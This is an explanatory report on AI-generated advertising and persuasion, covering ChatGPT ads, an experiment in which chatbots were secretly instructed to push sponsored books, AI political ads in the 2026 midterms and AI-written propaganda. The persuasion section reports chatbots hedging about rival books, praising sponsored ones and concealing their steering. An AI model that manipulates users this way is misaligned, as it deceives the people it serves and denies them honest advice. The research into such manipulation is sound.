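OpenAI doesn't give advertisers users' conversations with ChatGPT, but it does give them totals, such as the number of views and clicks. It also bars advertisements near sensitive subjects, which at launch included health, mental health and politics.

Some companies nevertheless offer to follow the audience elsewhere. *StackAdapt lets advertisers retarget ChatGPT ad viewers on CTV and display* (Rijo, 2026) reported in October that the advertising company StackAdapt was offering to show further advertisements, on websites and internet-connected televisions, to people who had seen one in ChatGPT. StackAdapt did not explain how it could match a view to a person when OpenAI supplies only totals. People who click are easier to follow, because the link can carry a tracking code to the advertiser's website, but most people who see an advertisement don't click.

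There is little public evidence of how well ChatGPT's advertisements work. OpenAI reported in March that they had not affected its measures of users' trust and that few people dismissed them, but gave no figures. In August it cited an online shop whose sales over 28 days were three times its spending on advertising. This is one example, chosen by the company that sold the advertising. The sales may also include purchases that would have happened anyway, since a person who asks a chatbot to compare running shoes is probably about to buy some.

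### Where people want the advertisement

An advertisement at the end of an answer is easy to miss, but readers seem to prefer it there once they know it is an advertisement. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 258 conversations and put the same short advertisement before, early in, late in or after the answer. Readers compared these versions in pairs, with and without a "Sponsored" label, and judged, among other things, which read more smoothly, which seemed more trustworthy and which advertisement they would rather click on.

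Readers generally preferred positions that made the advertisement harder to notice. Adding the label moved their preference towards the end of the answer. Persuasion knowledge may explain this. Readers can mistake an unlabelled product mention halfway through a list of tips for another tip, but once it is labelled, it interrupts the list.

Ai and colleagues measured stated preferences, not real clicks. A company can't solve this problem by asking a language model what people would prefer. Eight leading models judged the same pairs, and even the most consistent reversed about a quarter of their decisions when the researchers swapped the order of the two versions.

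### When the model does the selling

The answer itself was the same in every version those readers compared. A more powerful form of advertising would change the answer. A shop could instruct its chatbot to recommend a sponsor's products, and the model could write the pitch itself, fitting it to what the customer had just said.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested this on 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, believing that they would receive the book. The researchers secretly designated one in five of the books, chosen at random, as "sponsored". The chatbot ran on one of five models, three American (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) and two Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2).

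There were five groups:

- With search placement, sponsored books came first on each page of results.
- With chat placement, the chatbot showed a sponsored book first in a row of suggestions but described every book neutrally.
- With active persuasion, the chatbot had instructions to talk people into choosing a sponsored book.
- A fourth group had the same persuasive chatbot, but with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on the books it was promoting.
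- In the last group, the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

The main result is the sponsored-choice rate, the share of participants who picked a sponsored book. Choosing at random would give about 20 per cent. The table also shows how accurately participants identified the promoted books afterwards. Those who had noticed no bias scored zero.

| Group | Sponsored-choice rate | Detection accuracy |
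|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Active persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Active persuasion with label and warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself to the sponsored-choice rate, and chance could explain the gap of 4.4 points. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the rate by 34.4 points compared with chat placement alone. The five models did not differ significantly from one another.

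Salvi and colleagues use "persuasion rate" to mean the share of people who chose a sponsored book, including those who would have chosen one anyway. Research on broadcasting leaves those people out. Calculated that way from the difference between active persuasion and search placement, the rate is 38.8 ÷ 77.6, or 50 per cent. The main estimate for Fox News was 4 to 8 per cent, but a vote is much harder to influence than the choice of a free novel.

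### How the chatbots did it

The researchers sorted the chatbots' tactics into 11 kinds and compared how often each appeared in descriptions of sponsored and other books. When the chatbots actively persuaded, they described nearly every sponsored book with superlatives and emotional language that they didn't use for the others. They also linked sponsored books to the person's tastes more often, by 65 percentage points. They rarely made things up, and the difference between sponsored and other books was three points.

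They were just as active in putting people off the alternatives, adding more caveats and warnings to unsponsored books or describing them so flatly that there seemed little reason to want them. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. A customer who asked for a gripping thriller might read in detail why the sponsored one was perfect for her, and then that another was "a bit slow to start".

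These negative tactics were the most closely associated with success. Hedging about the other books had the strongest association with customers choosing a sponsored one, and thin descriptions were almost as strongly associated. Personalisation came third, with about half the association of hedging. The chatbots chose their own tactics, so these figures don't prove cause and effect. A customer already leaning towards the sponsored book, for example, may have drawn more personal remarks from the chatbot. But the figures suggest that a chatbot can sell without tailoring its pitch very well, because it also controls what the customer hears about the competition, whereas a television commercial can't control the commercial that follows it.

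When the researchers told the chatbots to conceal what they were doing, the chatbots promoted the sponsored options less strongly. The gap in length shrank to 29 words and the flat descriptions mostly disappeared. As a result, the sponsored-choice rate fell by about 20 points, but it was still well above the rate for chat placement, and fewer people noticed the promotion.

### Why the label did so little

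The label and the warning lowered the share of participants who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a reduction of about 12 points to a slight increase, so the label and warning may have had a useful effect that the experiment was too small to confirm. The researchers also tested the unlabelled chatbot in January and the labelled one in February, so the comparison is between two studies a few weeks apart. Even a 12-point reduction would have left nearly half the participants choosing a sponsored book.

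The detection rate of 35.1 per cent looks surprisingly low, given that people had seen labels on the screen. One possible explanation is that the survey asked whether they had noticed any bias or steering, and some may not have considered an openly sponsored suggestion biased. The researchers suggest that people noticed the label but didn't connect it to what the chatbot was telling them. A label on a book shows that somebody paid for its position, but not that the chatbot has been criticising the other four books.

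Only 22 per cent of people who used an unlabelled persuasive chatbot suspected that it was steering them, but about 80 per cent of those who did correctly named a promoted book. The low rate of suspicion fits the older idea that people don't draw on their persuasion knowledge when they are busy or when the motive isn't obvious.

### Would people stand by their choice?

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had created real conviction, because people who had been talked into a book should have been more likely to give it up.

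A simpler explanation is that the sponsored book suited people about as well as the others. All five of the chatbot's suggestions came from a search that matched the person's request, and the sponsored one was picked at random. People could therefore switch from one book to another without being any more or less attached to the one they chose. If the chatbot had made them really want the sponsored book, more of them should have turned down the dollar.

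The researchers then explained the experiment, named the sponsored books and offered the choice again. The share of people keeping their book fell by about five points in each of the three persuasion groups, by 3.2 points with chat placement and by 1.2 points with search placement, which chance could explain. Only about 35 per cent had kept their books to begin with, so a five-point fall is roughly one in seven of them. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the "Sponsored" labels. Hearing researchers describe the conversation as an attempt at manipulation seems to have influenced them more than the labels had.

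### How far the result carries

Most of these people preferred $1 to a book they had just chosen, although the average title in the catalogue cost $7.40, so they can't have cared much which book they chose. Someone buying a washing machine or a pension has more reason to check the advice and could easily do so, whereas the researchers had asked participants not to look books up on the web.

Random sponsorship also makes the result hard to apply to real advertising. As Salvi and colleagues point out, an advertiser whose product suited the customer well might do better than 61 per cent. One with an overpriced or unsuitable product might do much worse, though steering would harm the customer most in that case. If the makers of all five products paid for promotion, the chatbot could not favour them all, and the platform would probably sell its recommendation to the highest bidder.

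The experiment covered a single shopping session. Over time, customers might stop taking the chatbot's advice if it led them to buy three disappointing books, or trust it more if they liked the books.

ChatGPT's advertising, as OpenAI describes it, is much closer to chat placement than to active persuasion. It is more cautious than chat placement, because the advertisement is labelled and sits outside the recommendations. But the chatbots in the chat-placement and persuasion groups differed only in their instructions, which customers can't see. Customers have to trust the company, or an auditor with access to the system, to tell them whether anyone has instructed the model to favour a sponsor.

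A shopper might be able to undo some of the steering. Much of it seems to come from caveats and thin descriptions, so she could ask for the strengths and faults of every option at equal length, or ask which one the chatbot would choose if nobody were paying. None of the five groups was advised to try this. It would help only if the model gave her request priority over the shop's hidden instructions, and a shopper who suspects nothing has no reason to ask.

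### Talking to the seller

OpenAI has since begun testing "Sponsored Agents", chatbots that openly represent a business, which it introduced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* in September 2026. A person who clicks on an advertisement in ChatGPT can chat with an agent that the business sponsors. A furniture shop's agent might ask about the size of the room and then suggest a sofa.

The customer has clicked on an advertisement, so she is more likely to recognise a sales pitch than the participants who thought they were getting neutral advice. But she talks to the seller's agent in the same place where she gets help with her work or her health, and she may extend some of her trust in ChatGPT to the agent. The experiment with labelled books suggests that knowing about the sponsor might not protect her much. However, the agent doesn't control what she hears about rival sofas the way a shopping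 assistant does, and she can go back to ChatGPT and ask what is wrong with the sofa the agent recommended.

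## How have campaigns and governments used generated messages?

American campaigns have so far used generative AI mostly to make ordinary political advertisements more cheaply. The best-documented government operation used it to fill a fake news site. There is much less evidence that anyone has tailored political messages to each recipient.

### Advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, found that sponsors had spent more than $137 million by 11 October 2026 on 220 videos made at least partly with AI. It had found less than $50,000 in such spending for the 2024 elections, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. The table adds earlier counts from the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) and a post-election total from Deck (2026), in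 *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

| Date in 2026 | Advertisements found | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million |
| 11 October | 220 | more than $137 million |
| After the election | – | $187 million |

Deck's total comes from the journalism organisation Poynter, which may have counted differently.

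These sums estimate what sponsors paid to run the advertisements, not what they spent on AI. An advertisement counts even if AI supplied only a stock shot of a handshake. Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026) put total advertising for these elections at more than $7 billion by late October, while AdImpact, a commercial tracking firm, put it at more than $10 billion. The $187 million is less than 3 per cent of either total.

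The true total is probably higher. The Wesleyan researchers looked for advertisements that carried an AI notice, that journalists or AdImpact had reported as AI-made, or that looked AI-made to their own staff. They could easily have missed an advertisement with a convincing AI voice and no notice. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that only 27 per cent of the 220 advertisements had a notice. The true share may be even lower, because advertisements with a notice were the easiest to find.

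Republican sponsors accounted for 81 per cent of the advertisements and 88 per cent of the spending, while Democrats accounted for 12 per cent of the advertisements. Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, told Rogelberg that Republican voters were more likely to accept AI advertising because their party's leaders had praised the technology. Republican consultants also reported more daily use of AI than Democratic ones in a survey by their trade association. But consultants also use AI for scripts and fundraising emails. A count based mainly on what viewers can see would miss most of that use, so the gap between the parties could be smaller across all uses of AI than in videos.

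Republicans said they used AI because the advertisements were cheaper and easier to make than traditional commercials, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Speed probably mattered too, since a campaign may want to answer an opponent within hours.

### The Talarico advertisement

*Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Leal, 2026) describes the most widely discussed of these advertisements, which came from Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas. Paxton's Democratic opponent, James Talarico, appears to sit at a desk, rewriting the Book of Genesis and saying that "God was nonbinary" and created six genders. By the end, the video shows him drawing his own crowned face in crayon on an open Bible. Twenty seconds in, a notice at the bottom of the screen states that AI generated some of the video.

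Rogelberg called the speech fabricated, while Dale Leal wrote that it quoted remarks Talarico had made and put them in an invented scene. The scene matters even if the quotations are accurate, because it shows viewers a politician proposing to rewrite the Bible when he had only made a provocative remark about God in a debate.

The National Republican Senatorial Committee had used a similar method in March. PolitiFact reports that the committee's advertisement showed an AI-generated Talarico reading aloud posts he had written on X. Television campaigns could already print an opponent's words on the screen and have an actor read them. AI let the committee make Talarico appear to say the words himself, without needing footage of him doing so.

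Some researchers thought Paxton had taken a needless risk. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said he would probably have done better to present the quotations on their own, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026). Cailin O'Connor of the University of California, Irvine, warned that the emotional effect could last even when viewers knew a video was synthetic. In a survey that Greenwood cites, 95 per cent of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. Most also disapproved of milder uses, with 84 per cent objecting to a campaign generating a voice that sounded like its own candidate.

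Paxton probably reached much of his audience without paying for it. He posted the video on X, and news organisations then described it at length. Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 elections* (2026) reports that his campaign spent almost nothing on advertising from 8 to 27 September, although outside groups spent heavily on the race. "Daisy" spread in much the same way in 1964, after one paid showing.

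Many of the generated campaign videos have been absurd. *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever* (Rahmanan, 2026) describes one in which New York's governor and New York City's mayor garden together while plotting to raise the cost of living. It suggests that getting people to watch and share such videos has become as important as changing anyone's mind, which may explain the absurdity. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* makes a similar, admittedly speculative suggestion based on one candidate's campaign for mayor. Videos that delight existing supporters can bring in donations and followers from across the country, although only city residents can vote for the mayor.

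### One film for everyone

The advertisements in the Wesleyan count were mass messages. They ran on broadcast television, internet-connected television and websites. Campaigns could microtarget them on some of these services, but the content of each advertisement stayed the same. The spending also suggests wide distribution. The $137 million total averages about $620,000 for each of the 220 advertisements, which would buy more than 12 million impressions at $50 per thousand, the price that campaigns reported from the 2024 election.

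The count was not designed to find tailored messages, though. If a campaign had used a language model to write 10,000 versions of a text advertisement, none would have contained a suspicious picture, and few journalists would have seen more than one.

The closest thing to tailored messages in the 2026 campaign was conversation with chatbots. In May, Deseret News (2026) reported that AI chatbots were giving voters candidates' talking points in private text messages. *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*, the version of the article published by the Utah broadcaster KSL, describes this as personalised outreach. A chatbot can answer a voter's own question about taxes or abortion, which a film cannot. Campaigns may also be able to start these conversations more cheaply than Chen and colleagues, who had to advertise for participants, because campaigns often already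 have voters' telephone numbers. But voters can ignore a text message as easily as an advertisement, and the number of texts sent would be a poor guide to how many people replied.

Javaid (2026), in *Postmortem of AI ads*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that the data that AI companies gathered during this campaign would help them serve future advertisements to "hyper-specific audiences". This could make targeting more precise, but it would not necessarily make the messages better suited to their audiences.

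### Did the advertisements change votes?

Talarico won, and Republicans, who had paid for most of the AI advertisements, lost heavily across the country. Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had much left to try.

The results make it unlikely that AI advertisements have an overwhelming effect, but they cannot show that the effect was zero. A candidate who lost by five points might have lost by six without the advertisements, or an unpopular video might have turned a narrow defeat into a larger one. Telling these cases apart would take a randomised test like the one Rick Perry's campaign allowed in 2006, and no such test of the 2026 advertisements seems to have appeared.

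A Utah Valley University study found that deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of people) changed opinions about as much as real recordings did, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. If AI advertisements work about as well as the ordinary ones that Coppock and colleagues tested, their effect is probably small, and campaigns benefit mainly by spending less on production.

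Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Axios that he worried less about AI fooling people than about dishonest politicians dismissing real recordings as fake. Ridout feared that some voters would give up trying to work out what was true. That could affect both parties equally and so not show up in the election result.

### Indonesia and India

During Indonesia's 2024 election campaign, the deputy chairman of the Golkar party posted a video on X in which an AI-generated version of former president Suharto endorsed the party's candidates (NPR, 2024). Suharto had ruled the country as a dictator for three decades and died in 2008. His son-in-law, whom Golkar also supported, won the presidency soon after the video appeared, but that does not show whether the video helped him. AI gave Golkar an endorsement it could not have filmed at any price, though every viewer saw the same video.

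Indian campaigns went further towards mass customisation that spring. Some candidates sent telephone calls and videos in which a copy of their voice or face greeted the voter by name. *Wired* magazine reported in May 2024 that, according to a large Indian messaging company, there had been more than 50 million calls with cloned voices in the two months before voting began. That is the number of calls made, and the number of people who listened must be well below it.

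The tailoring was mostly shallow. Campaigns could change the name or language of a recorded message without knowing which argument would persuade the voter. Changing the name, much as Carvana changed the date and the car in its videos, may hold someone's attention for a few seconds longer. In a country with as many languages as India, a translated message may be the only one a voter can follow.

### An early test of AI-written propaganda

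Unlike candidates, governments that run covert propaganda must hide who is speaking, and they often do so by publishing articles that look like independent news. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model could write such articles in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT appeared. The researchers recruited 8,221 American adults and started with six real articles that investigators had traced to campaigns probably aligned with Iran or Russia. One article argued that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. The researchers then had GPT-3 write three articles on each of the six subjects.

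Each participant read articles on two of the subjects and said how much they agreed with the main claim of each. For comparison, they also gave their opinion on the other four subjects without reading anything.

| What people read on the subject | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| Any of GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
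| GPT-3's articles, from better instructions | 46.4% |
| The best of three on each subject, from better instructions | 52.7% |

GPT-3 alone was slightly less persuasive than the human propagandists, but roughly matched them with a little help from a fluent English speaker. The last row shows an apparent advantage for the model, but a new group of readers would probably have agreed with those articles somewhat less often. The researchers chose them because they got the most agreement in this same experiment, and articles chosen that way usually owe part of their lead to luck.

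The persuasion rate, calculated in the same way as for broadcasters, was about 30 per cent for the original articles and 25 per cent for those written by GPT-3. These rates are several times the main estimate for Fox News, but they come from a survey experiment on subjects most Americans know little about. Agreeing that sanctions have caused a shortage of medicine in Syria is also a much smaller step than changing one's vote.

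None of the articles was tailored to a particular group. Goldstein and colleagues found that their effects were fairly similar across party, age and other groups, which suggests that a propagandist would have gained little by writing a separate version for each.

### A Russian-linked site before and after AI

Wack and colleagues studied DC Weekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists, and was part of a Russian network that spread false stories about Ukraine. Until September 2023, its operators mostly copied articles from other sites word for word. Then they began using GPT-3 to rewrite articles with a political slant. They published some articles with the model's notes still in them. One note was about the article's critical tone towards American support for the war in Ukraine.

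In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues analysed 22,889 of the site's articles from April to November 2023, which they had collected before its exposure became public. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in a busy period earlier in the year. The researchers chose that period because output had dropped in the two months just before the switch, and a comparison with those months would have exaggerated the increase.

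The range of subjects widened too. The researchers' measure of variety rose by about half, from an average of 0.29 to 0.45. They calculated it separately for each article, so it shows that a typical article touched on more subjects. It doesn't directly show that coverage as a whole was broader, but other evidence supports that. The operators could now take articles from Fox News and Russian state media because the model translated them and added the slant. Before, they had depended on a few strongly partisan sites whose tone already suited them. Articles about guns and crime also became more common, even after the researchers allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

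In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the older ones, and the site no less credible. So the operators got more articles of about the same quality, which is a saving in production. The study had no comparison site that continued without AI, and Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other things inside the operation may have changed at the same time. For instance, its budget might have grown.

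The most damaging stories do not seem to have depended on volume. DC Weekly helped spread a false claim that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. Wack and colleagues describe such stories as carefully crafted, and think the thousands of rewritten articles served mainly to make the site look genuine. Unlike the Nazi and Rwandan radio stations, a new website has no audience yet, so it has to look trustworthy enough for somebody who does have one to pass its stories on.

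### Counting only the operations that somebody found

AI companies also publish reports on propagandists they have caught using their models. In May 2024 OpenAI described five covert operations it had shut down, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, which had used its models to write comments and articles, translate text and correct grammar. None scored above two on a six-level scale of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts, which means few real people had taken notice. Those models are now far out of date, so the operations' poor results are weak evidence about what a skilled operator could achieve in late 2026.

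Academic research often shows what a model can produce without showing that anybody would read it. The review *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI* describes a test in which publicly available models rapidly wrote 102 blog articles containing tailored health disinformation. The test shows only that such articles are easy to produce.

All the evidence on real operations comes from the ones that investigators detected, and these may not be typical. Suppose 70 operations are careless and 30 are careful, and investigators find half of the careless ones and a tenth of the careful ones. Their reports then cover 35 careless operations and three careful ones, so careful operations seem to make up about 8 per cent of the total instead of 30 per cent. If the careful ones also attract more readers, the reports will understate how much attention a typical operation gets.

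Researchers knew that DC Weekly used GPT-3 partly because its operators forgot to delete the model's notes. If the operators had checked the articles before publishing them, they might have passed for busy human editors. AI companies can see only what people do on their own services, so their reports will not include a propagandist who runs an open model on a private computer, however large the operation is.

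The opposite error is also possible, because journalists are more likely to trace a false story to its source after a member of Congress has repeated it than if nobody has read it. The known operations may therefore include an unusual number of successes. To find out which error is larger, researchers would have to record what a random sample of people see online over several months and trace where it came from. They would miss the sources they could not identify, but they would at least learn how much of an ordinary person's reading comes from sites like DC Weekly.

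## Does it matter that people no longer see the same message?

In 1964 a researcher, a journalist or the staff of a candidate under attack could find out which political advertisements Americans were seeing by switching on a television. Barry Goldwater's campaign could see the "Daisy" advertisement when everyone else did and answer it the next day. Viewers knew that millions of others were watching the same programmes, so they could mention the advertisement at work and expect people to know what they meant.

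Persuasion experiments usually test one person at a time, so they mostly miss the effects of people no longer seeing the same message. A broadcast and a private message could each move opinion by two points and still differ in whether anyone could catch a lie.

### Knowing that others know

Some purchases make sense only if other people make them too. In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) calls such cases coordination problems and argues that solving them takes "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In his example, two colleagues are on a crowded bus when a friend on the pavement shouts an invitation to a drink. Each would get off only if the other did. If both hear the friend but neither can tell whether the other heard, both may stay on the bus.

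A popular broadcast creates common knowledge easily, because its viewers know it is popular. The Discover credit card was introduced in six commercials during the 1986 Super Bowl, the final of the American football season. Shoppers want a card that shops accept, and shopkeepers want to accept the cards their customers carry. A letter could have described the card just as well, but shoppers reading it would not have known that shopkeepers had heard of the card too.

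Chwe counted the commercials shown during the Super Bowl from 1989 to 2000 and found 86 for beer, 71 for soft drinks and 70 for cars, but only two each for batteries and breakfast cereals. People drink beer with friends and may prefer a brand their friends know, but they have little reason to care which batteries other people use. The number of men watching could explain the beer commercials, but it explains those for soft drinks and credit cards less well.

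Chwe also studied 119 brands that advertised on the three main networks in 1988 and 1989. Makers of "social" goods, such as beer, pizza and computers, paid an average of $10.20 to reach a thousand households, while makers of other goods paid $5.40. Most of this gap disappeared when he allowed for differences in the audiences, such as age and income, leaving a premium of $1.17. Thirteen of the 18 social brands were beers, so the result may have more to do with beer than with common knowledge, as he acknowledges.

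Advertisers still pay a lot to reach a shared audience. Dubach, in *Economics of a Super Bowl Ad*, puts the price of a 2026 Super Bowl ad at $8 million for about 125 million viewers. That is $64 per thousand viewers, compared with $20 to $30 for ordinary prime-time television and $5 to $10 on TikTok. Common knowledge, where viewers know that others are seeing the same ad, may be only part of the reason. Hartmann and Klapper (2018) point out that Super Bowl viewers pay attention to the commercials, which would make the airtime valuable even if nobody cared who else was watching.

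A radio soap opera provides more direct evidence. Chwe reports in *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge* that the programme had an effect when people heard it over a village loudspeaker or at community meetings, and seemed to work only when they knew that others had heard it. A survey experiment in which each person listened alone could have missed that effect.

A private message can claim that everyone is buying something, but the recipient can't see whether that is true. Publicists made false claims about popularity long before AI. When Harry Reichenbach, an early theatre publicist, learned that a rival theatre was about to open with two plays the town had never seen, he placed a newspaper advertisement saying that his client would not revive them because half the town already knew the lines. But his advertisement was public, so readers could ask each other whether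 anyone had seen the plays. Checking this way is harder if each person gets a different claim about what "people like you" are doing.

The mass audience was shrinking long before generative AI. According to a figure that Chwe quotes, a 1990s hit such as *Seinfeld* drew only a third of the audience share of the biggest hits of the 1960s. Cable television and then the internet divided viewers further. Still, until recently, two farmers in the same targeted group usually saw the same advertisement. With generated messages, they may see different ones.

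### What an expensive advertisement tells the buyer

Many commercials contain almost no information. In the 1970s the economist Phillip Nelson argued that they could still be informative, because a company that spends heavily on advertising must expect customers to come back. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts later worked out a mathematical version of the argument.

Suppose two companies each launch a soft drink. For either company, a $1 million campaign would persuade a million people to try a bottle, at a profit of 50 cents a bottle. Of those who try the first drink, 60 per cent like it and buy ten more bottles, but only 5 per cent of those who try the second do the same. The first company earns $3.5 million before paying for the campaign, and the second earns $750,000. Only the first would make money by advertising, so buyers can take the campaign as a sign of quality even if it shows only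 a celebrity on a beach.

The signal fails if the bad drink is cheap enough to make. At a profit of 90 cents a bottle, the second company would earn $1.35 million and could afford the campaign too. Studies of whether companies that advertise more have better products have had mixed results.

A large campaign is still expensive even if AI makes the advertisements, but online buyers often can't see how large it is. Super Bowl viewers know that the commercials are very expensive, while someone who sees an advertisement on her phone can't tell whether the company spent $10 or $1 million.

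Some of the signal can survive online. *Does Advertising Serve as a Signal?* (Sahni and Nair, 2016) reports an experiment with about 200,000 users of Zomato, a restaurant-search app, in 13 Asian cities. Some users saw a restaurant's listing labelled as a paid advertisement, while others saw the same listing in the same position without the label. The label raised calls to the restaurants by 77 per cent. The effect was largest when people had little information about the restaurant, such as when they were searching outside their usual city or few customers had rated it.

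Researchers usually find the opposite for sponsored entertainment, where labels tend to lower people's opinion of the brand. The Zomato users were already looking for somewhere to eat, and may have reasoned that a restaurant that paid to advertise was probably a serious business. The researchers counted calls but did not count meals or repeat visits.

Tailoring a message can show that the sender took trouble over the recipient. A handwritten note from a shopkeeper does this, but the same note means much less if software wrote it. Nobody seems to have measured this change in advertising, but two studies have measured something similar in hiring, using data from Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs and send a written proposal with each bid.

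*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that before language models, customising a proposal to the job by one standard deviation more improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, when most bids were between $30 and $250. Workers who sent more customised proposals were also more likely to complete the job successfully. After language models spread, employers valued customisation much less, and it no longer predicted success.

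In April 2023 the site gave some of its workers a tool that wrote a tailored proposal in one click. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer then fell by 52 per cent. It fell even for proposals written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell them apart. The correlation between replies and workers' reputation scores rose by 22 per cent.

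The analogy with advertising is loose, because writing took most of the effort in a job proposal but is only a small part of the cost of a large advertising campaign. But if customers respond as these employers did, they will give less weight to how well a message suits them and more to whether they know the brand, which would favour established companies over new ones.

### Different promises to different voters

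Politicians have always varied what they say. Medienanstalt NRW, a German media regulator, points out in a study of the 2019 European election that a politician will probably talk about different things to farmers and to trade unionists. Private political messages are not new either. John F. Kennedy's 1960 campaign gave African American churches two million copies of a pamphlet about his support for civil rights.

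The danger is that a candidate could win by telling each group something the other would object to. Titova (2025), in *Targeted Advertising in Elections*, shows mathematically how a candidate could do this without lying. In her numerical example, restated here as a local tax, one group of voters would like a $20 cut and another would like a $40 rise. A challenger needs both groups to win, and his plan could be anything from a $100 cut to a $100 rise. If he announces it publicly he loses, because a cut puts off the second group and a rise puts off the first. A vague public statement also fails, because any range of possible plans that attracts one group puts off the other.

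Now suppose he plans a $10 cut and can talk to the groups separately. He shows the first group evidence that the change will be between a $40 cut and a $20 rise. He shows the second that it will be between a $40 cut and an $80 rise. Both statements are true. Titova assumes that voters consider every plan in the range equally likely and mind a big disappointment much more than a small one. On those assumptions, each range is just good enough to win that group's support, and the second group votes for a tax cut that it doesn't want. The method works for 30 per cent of the plans he might have, while a public campaign would never work. His chances improve if the second group wants an even bigger rise, because it is then more dissatisfied with the present tax.

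The result depends on the two groups not telling each other what they heard, and on only the challenger sending private messages. If his opponent could do the same, voters might learn the full truth. The challenger must also give voters facts they can verify, because the voters in Titova's model ignore empty promises. Real voters may be more trusting, in which case a candidate could get away with telling the groups contradictory things.

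A campaign could also make incompatible promises by accident, because a language model can add promises that nobody requested. For *Generative AI in Political Advertising*, LaChapelle and Tucker (2023) asked ChatGPT to write a social media advertisement for a fictional candidate. The advertisement promised that she would create local jobs and lower the price of prescription drugs, neither of which was in their request. They used an early version of ChatGPT, and newer models may follow instructions better. But a campaign that asks for hundreds of versions and reads only a few could still make promises it doesn't know about.

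### How much do campaigns vary their messages?

The clearest example of conflicting messages comes from Germany and did not need generative AI. PPC Land's *Microtargeting practices raise privacy concerns ahead of snap election* reports that the liberal FDP showed Facebook users with "green" interests an advertisement promising climate protection through state limits on carbon dioxide. Frequent travellers saw one stressing the party's opposition to state measures. A party could defend both, for instance by supporting a national limit on emissions while opposing restrictions on flights. But someone who saw only one advertisement would have a very different idea of the party from someone who saw only the other, much as in Titova's example.

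It is hard to know how common this is. European Data Journalism Network's *How parties court voters online* reports that German parties described fairly crude targeting. The conservative CDU said it targeted only by postcode, and the FDP said it targeted by gender and region and also reached people who had interacted with its content. These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that targets by postcode can still make different promises in different towns.

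*Paid Voices vs. Public Feeds* (2026) found that the emphasis of climate advertisements on Meta's platforms varied by audience. Democratic-leaning audiences saw more about solutions and scientific authority, while Republican-leaning audiences saw more about institutions and crisis. Men saw more economic arguments and women more moral ones. These are averages across many advertisers, so they do not show that any single advertiser told two groups different things.

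The platform may also have caused some of the differences. *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019) tested advertisements from Donald Trump's and Bernie Sanders's campaigns and found that Facebook's system delivered them unevenly to liberals and conservatives because of their content. A campaign that wants to reach both sides with the same message may therefore fail.

The evidence so far suggests that advertisers mostly change the emphasis of their message for different audiences, though a few of the messages are hard to reconcile with each other. The count of AI advertisements in the 2026 American midterms doesn't settle the question, because it would have missed contradictory messages sent privately.

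### What an archive can record

Titova proposes publishing every political advertisement, so that voters and rivals can see what a candidate has told everyone else. Meta and Google already run public archives, but these have gaps. When Medienanstalt NRW collected about 34,000 German advertisements from each company in 2019, it found that some had nothing to do with politics and that some political ones were missing. Google identified political advertisements by who had placed them, and Facebook tried to identify them by content.

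Meta's archive also records who saw an advertisement but not whom the advertiser was trying to reach, as *How Do US Congress Members Advertise Climate Change* (2023) points out. The archives don't make it easy to find AI-made material either. In CSMaP's *When it Comes to Understanding AI’s Impact on Elections*, researchers at New York University describe searching through political advertisements by hand.

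An archive could hold 10,000 finished versions of an advertisement. No journalist would read them all, but software could sort them by subject and pick out pairs that seem to conflict. A message that a model writes when a voter opens the page is harder to archive, because there is no finished advertisement to submit beforehand. The platform would have to save each message as it sent it.

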